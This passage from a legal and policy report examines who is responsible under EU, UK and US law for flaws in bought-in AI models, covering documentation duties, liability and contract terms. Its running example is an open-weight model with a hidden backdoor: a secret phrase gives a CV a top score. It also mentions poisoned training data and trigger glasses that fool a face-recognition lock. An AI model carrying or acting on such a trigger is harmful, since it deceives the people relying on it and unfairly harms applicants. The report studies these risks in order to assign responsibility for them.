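| Hash | Computed from the downloaded file | None, because the firm has no file |
| Training data and limitations | Whatever the publisher has posted | Whatever the supplier discloses |
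| Data flow | A download from the hub | The address of the supplier's API |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks firms to list the outside APIs that a system uses and to document how those APIs log and use data. From this, a customer can at least learn that data leaves the firm's servers. But if the supplier doesn't mention AI, the firm has no reason to list the service as an AI component, and its bill of materials may omit the model while appearing complete. Even an accurate entry goes out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model.

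The firm therefore depends on what its suppliers tell it. It can ask each one for a bill covering the supplier's own models and the outside services it uses, and require notice in the contract before an update adds an AI feature or changes the model. A right to switch the new feature off also helps, because with notice alone the firm must either accept the model or find another translation service. A small customer may not get any of these terms, but it can still write "unknown" in its own bill, which is more useful to its customers than leaving the entry out.

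## European rules on responsibility for a bought-in model

A firm can be legally responsible for what a supplier's model does even when it lacks information about the model. Three EU laws matter most here. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The new Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must compensate someone harmed by a defective product.

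Suppose a small EU firm sells a CV-screening tool to employers. The tool scores applicants with an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the firm fine-tuned on 20,000 old CVs. It also sends each CV to a US company's API, which writes a summary for the recruiter. Unknown to the firm, the downloaded model has a backdoor that gives a top score to any CV containing a certain phrase. People who know the phrase get interviews in place of better-qualified applicants.

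The company that could have prevented a flaw may not be the one that should have checked for it, and a third company may have to pay for it. The rules also start to apply on different dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaching those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
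| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

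The high-risk rules for recruitment were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### The firm as provider of a high-risk system

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The firm is therefore the provider of the CV tool, even though other companies made both of its models. The US company is the provider of its own model, and the employers who use the tool are "deployers".

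The National Law Review lists employment among the high-risk uses whose rules now start in December 2027. The Act exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, so a tool that scores applicants is unlikely to be exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help firms classify their systems. They are not binding, and the Commission has not yet published its guidelines on what providers must do.

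A high-risk provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make the system accurate and secure. Article 15 of the Act specifically requires appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to model poisoning, which means tampering with a pre-trained component. The firm is therefore responsible for dealing with the backdoor in the model it downloaded. The Act does not require proof that a model is clean, which no efficient scan can give for an arbitrary model. A firm that had checked the publisher's signature and had a person review every rejection could at least show that it took some precautions. How many precautions are enough will depend on standards that are not finished.

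The firm may avoid these duties for years if it starts selling the tool before 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules then apply only if the firm significantly changes the tool's design after that date. The exception is tools intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives the firm a reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available, because switching models might count as a significant change. The Omnibus does not settle whether the tool's design also changes when the API company replaces the model but keeps its name.

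Other companies can also become providers under the current rules, which are on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. An employer that puts its own name on the CV tool and resells it becomes a provider, though a contract can divide the work differently. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes a provider, as does anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruiter who sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could fall under this last rule.

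### What the firm can demand from its suppliers

Article 53 gives the firm its clearest right to information. It requires makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to give documentation to firms that build AI systems on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation includes the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The US company must give the firm these documents even though the company is based outside the EU.

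The documents would help the firm choose a model, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that suppliers may protect trade secrets, and the article gives customers no right to inspect the weights or the training run. Suppliers must keep the documentation up to date, but Article 53 does not require them to warn customers before changing a model.

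Makers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. These reports need not also be sent to the firms that build on the models, so a firm may still hear about a break-in from the news.

The publisher of the open-weight model may owe the firm less, because Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they are among the most capable. The publisher must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the AI Act, the publisher is the model's provider, so a hub such as Hugging Face does not have to supply the documentation just because it hosts the files.

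Many models described as open do not qualify for this exemption. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) excludes models whose makers charge for access, and those whose licences forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. A firm may therefore be entitled to more documentation for a model with a restrictive licence than for one with a free licence.

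From December 2027, Article 25 will also require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

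| | Open-weight model under a free licence | US company's API |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation under Article 53 | Not required, unless the model is among the most capable | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
| Written agreement under Article 25, from December 2027 | Required if the model is general-purpose | Required |

Both models in the table are assumed to be general-purpose. The table also shows an inconsistency in the Act. The publisher of a free general-purpose model does not have to give the firm any documentation under Article 53, but does have to sign an agreement about information under Article 25. The agreement requirement seems hard to apply when thousands of firms download a model without contacting its publisher. The Act does not say whether a standard licence would count as the agreement.

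A smaller free model that does only one task falls under the exemption, so its publisher does not have to make an agreement with the firm. The Act's reasoning, given on the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, is that people who share free components should not have to meet the needs of every company that uses them. The recital encourages publishers to provide model cards, which describe a model and its limits, but does not require this.

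The Omnibus strengthened Article 25 for firms that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider has to give them technical documentation, tell them about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of service may be enough. The opt-out does not cover the duty to make a written agreement, but a supplier whose terms forbid high-risk uses could argue that the firm had no right to use its model at all.

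Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The duty to make an agreement applies to both sides, so a regulator could fine a large supplier that refused to sign, but it could also fine the firm for selling its tool without an agreement.

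### When fine-tuning makes the firm a model provider

The firm has changed the downloaded model, so it might also count as the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. The Commission's guidelines make this unlikely. They treat a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, they ask whether

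C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_orig is the computing used to train the original model and C_mod is the computing used to modify it. Both are counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model reads during training. Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its publisher trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough boundary for general-purpose models. The threshold for the firm is a third of that total, or 2.4 × 10²³.

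If each of the firm's 20,000 CVs has 1,000 tokens and the firm trains the model on them three times, the model processes 60 million tokens. Fine-tuning then takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/83,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 billion CVs used three times each.

Publishers don't always disclose how much computing they used. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the figure, the Commission replaces it with a fixed value. The threshold is then a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable ones. The firm would still be more than 11,000 times below the lower threshold.

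The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly changed what the models could do. Similarly, Souly and colleagues needed only a small number of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. But a low threshold would make thousands of small firms document models they had barely altered. A firm below the threshold is still responsible as the provider of the CV tool and has to test the whole tool.

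A firm that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. The Commission expects few firms to cross it at present. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Firms that fine-tune through an API are harder to classify. The Commission wants to decide case by case whether the customer or the API company has modified the model, and considers control of the weights an important factor. If the weights never leave the API company, the company is more likely to count as having modified the model.

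A firm can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a publisher has released a model only outside the EU and clearly excluded its use within the EU, the Commission considers a firm that sells a product containing the model in the EU to be the model's provider. The firm would then have to document a training run it knows nothing about, so it should check the licence for regional restrictions before building anything.

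### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include devices and software, such as a program that employers install on their own computers. It may not cover the CV tool if employers use it only through a website. "Remote data processing" counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the processing software or is responsible for its development.

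If the firm sells an installed program that sends CVs to the firm's own server for scoring, the server's software is part of the product. The US company's API probably isn't, because that company designed it for customers in general. The firm would still have to consider the API in its risk assessment, since a manipulated answer could affect the product.

From December 2027, Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including free and open-source ones. The Act's recitals suggest checking whether a component gets regular security updates and whether public databases list known vulnerabilities for it. Both checks work better for ordinary software than for models, because warnings about models rarely reach the developers who use them.

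It is also unclear whether a file of weights counts as a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code, whereas weights are numbers. A cautious firm will treat the model as a component, because a court could decide that weights and the code that runs them belong together. The software bill of materials that the Act requires may omit the model, since it only has to cover the product's top-level dependencies.

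The reporting duty already applies, even to products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

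If the firm found that applicants were using the secret phrase, it would probably have to report the backdoor. But it may not notice for a long time, because an applicant with an undeserved top score looks much like a good applicant. Once the full Act applies, the firm will also have to tell a component's maintainer about any vulnerability it finds in that component. The Act does little to ensure that a non-commercial publisher informs the firm.

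Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can save work under the AI Act. A high-risk system that falls under both laws and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its official declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus added this rule to the AI Act to make it easier to find. Neither law provides compensation for a rejected applicant.

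### The Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, so the CV tool is a product under this law even if it falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

But the directive probably won't help the applicants who lost interviews to people who knew the phrase. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Wages lost without any such damage are a purely economic loss, and under the recitals, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable under the directive.

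Applicants would have to rely on other laws. Someone whom the tool rejected because of age or sex could sue the employer under national equality law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, would let someone whose data leaked claim against both the employer and a company that processes data for it. The employer would then probably try to recover its costs from the firm under their contract. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have made some of these claims easier to prove.

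The directive matters much more for the face-recognition lock. If a burglar used the trigger glasses to enter a flat and injured the tenant, the tenant could claim against the lock maker. The burglar's part in the harm would not reduce the lock maker's liability towards the tenant. The company that supplied the defective model could also be liable, as the maker of a component. A digital service that the product needs to work can also be a component, and this may include an API.

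The tenant could claim the full amount from either company. The claim will often be against the lock maker, which is easier to find and may be the only one based in the EU. The lock maker could then try to recover the money from the model's supplier. If the model was free software supplied outside any commercial activity, its supplier is not liable under the directive and the lock maker has to pay alone.

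A tenant would find it hard to prove that a model is defective. The directive therefore lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

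A company has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, and the lock maker may not have the training records. But without them it would struggle to rebut a presumption, so product makers have a strong reason to obtain these records when they buy a model.

Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An undetectable backdoor like those Goldwasser and colleagues described seems a good candidate for this defence. A court might still reject it, for example because the backdoor could have been discovered at the supplier, whose staff planted it. Countries may also restrict the defence.

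These differences matter because a directive takes effect through national laws. Countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass them, and a firm that sells in several countries needs to check the law in each. The 1985 directive still applies to products placed on the market up to that date. A contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under either directive, but two companies can use one to agree how they share the cost.

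### What API contracts promise

In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic left most of that cost with the customer. Both companies revise their terms often, so a firm should read the current version before relying on this.

| Terms in 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will largely match its documentation | The service comes "as is" |
| Claims by outsiders that the company pays for | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
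| General limit on liability | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |

Both companies promised to defend customers if, for example, an author claimed that a model's training had infringed copyright. This promise, called an indemnity, did not cover a rejected applicant's claim or a claim about a backdoor. Both sets of terms also excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits.

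Suppose the firm pays €500 a month for its API, and an API fault leads to a €40,000 settlement with an employer. Under such a limit, the firm could recover at most €6,000 from the API company, and only if it could show that the company broke the contract. OpenAI's warranty might not help, because a model can match its documentation and still give unfair answers.

API companies set these limits because a customer who pays €500 a month could build anything from a joke generator to a hospital's triage tool, and the company cannot price the risk of each. Large customers can sometimes negotiate higher limits. A small firm can buy insurance or pass on some of the risk by limiting its own liability to employers.

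### The United Kingdom and the United States

The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary, so firms cannot be fined for ignoring it. One of its 13 principles covers securing the supply chain. Under the code, an organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model should record why, for instance because no other supplier exists, and put other safeguards in place. This suits firms that use open-weight models better than a simple ban would.

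Compensation in the UK depends on older law. Parliament wrote the Consumer Protection Act 1987 with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, took on a review of product liability in 2025. A British firm that sells its CV tool in the EU still has to follow the AI Act.

The United States has no general federal law that divides responsibility for a bought-in model between its maker and the firm that uses it. Product liability is mainly state law, and contracts and existing discrimination law cover much of the rest. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of a widely used recruitment platform instead of the employers that had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025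 she allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim.

Those rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated, but they suggest that a firm selling a CV tool in the US could face claims directly from applicants, even if it has never dealt with them. The firm's contract would largely determine whether it could pass the claim on to the maker of the model inside the tool.

### Who should bear the duty

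The main argument for putting duties on product makers is that they choose the supplier and know what the product is for. The publisher of a general model cannot know that somebody will use it to rank applicants, and cannot decide whether a person should review each rejection, but the product maker can easily do both. Without legal duties, many firms would have little reason to check a model closely, and the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied suggests that such checks are not routine.

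Injured people also need to be able to find someone to hold responsible. A tenant knows who made the lock but has no way of knowing who trained the model inside it.

However, product makers may lack the access they need to comply. A duty to check does little good if the check cannot work, as with a well-hidden backdoor, and it may lead small firms to collect documents that protect them in court without making the product safer. The firm in the example also has very little power to make a large US company answer its questions.

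CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues that AI supply chains are more complex and change faster than the AI Act's fixed roles allow for. The CV tool is a simple case, but even its API company might rent servers from a third company or buy part of its service from a fourth.

Moving all the duties to suppliers would cause other problems. A supplier liable for every use of its model might forbid high-risk uses such as recruitment and medicine, or charge more than small firms could pay. Volunteers might stop publishing free models.

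The most reasonable division makes product makers responsible for the choice of supplier, the tests and the limits on what the product can do, and suppliers responsible for the training and what they disclose about it. The July 2026 changes to Article 25 move the AI Act in this direction by adding rights to technical access and to information about failure modes, and fines for companies that withhold them. The opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses weakens these rights considerably. The division of costs has changed less, because a supplier can still limit by contract what it owes the product maker.

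The AI Office may also publish voluntary template terms for contracts between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers. These could save a small firm the cost of drafting its own terms and support its position in negotiations, but a large API company can refuse them and offer its standard terms instead.
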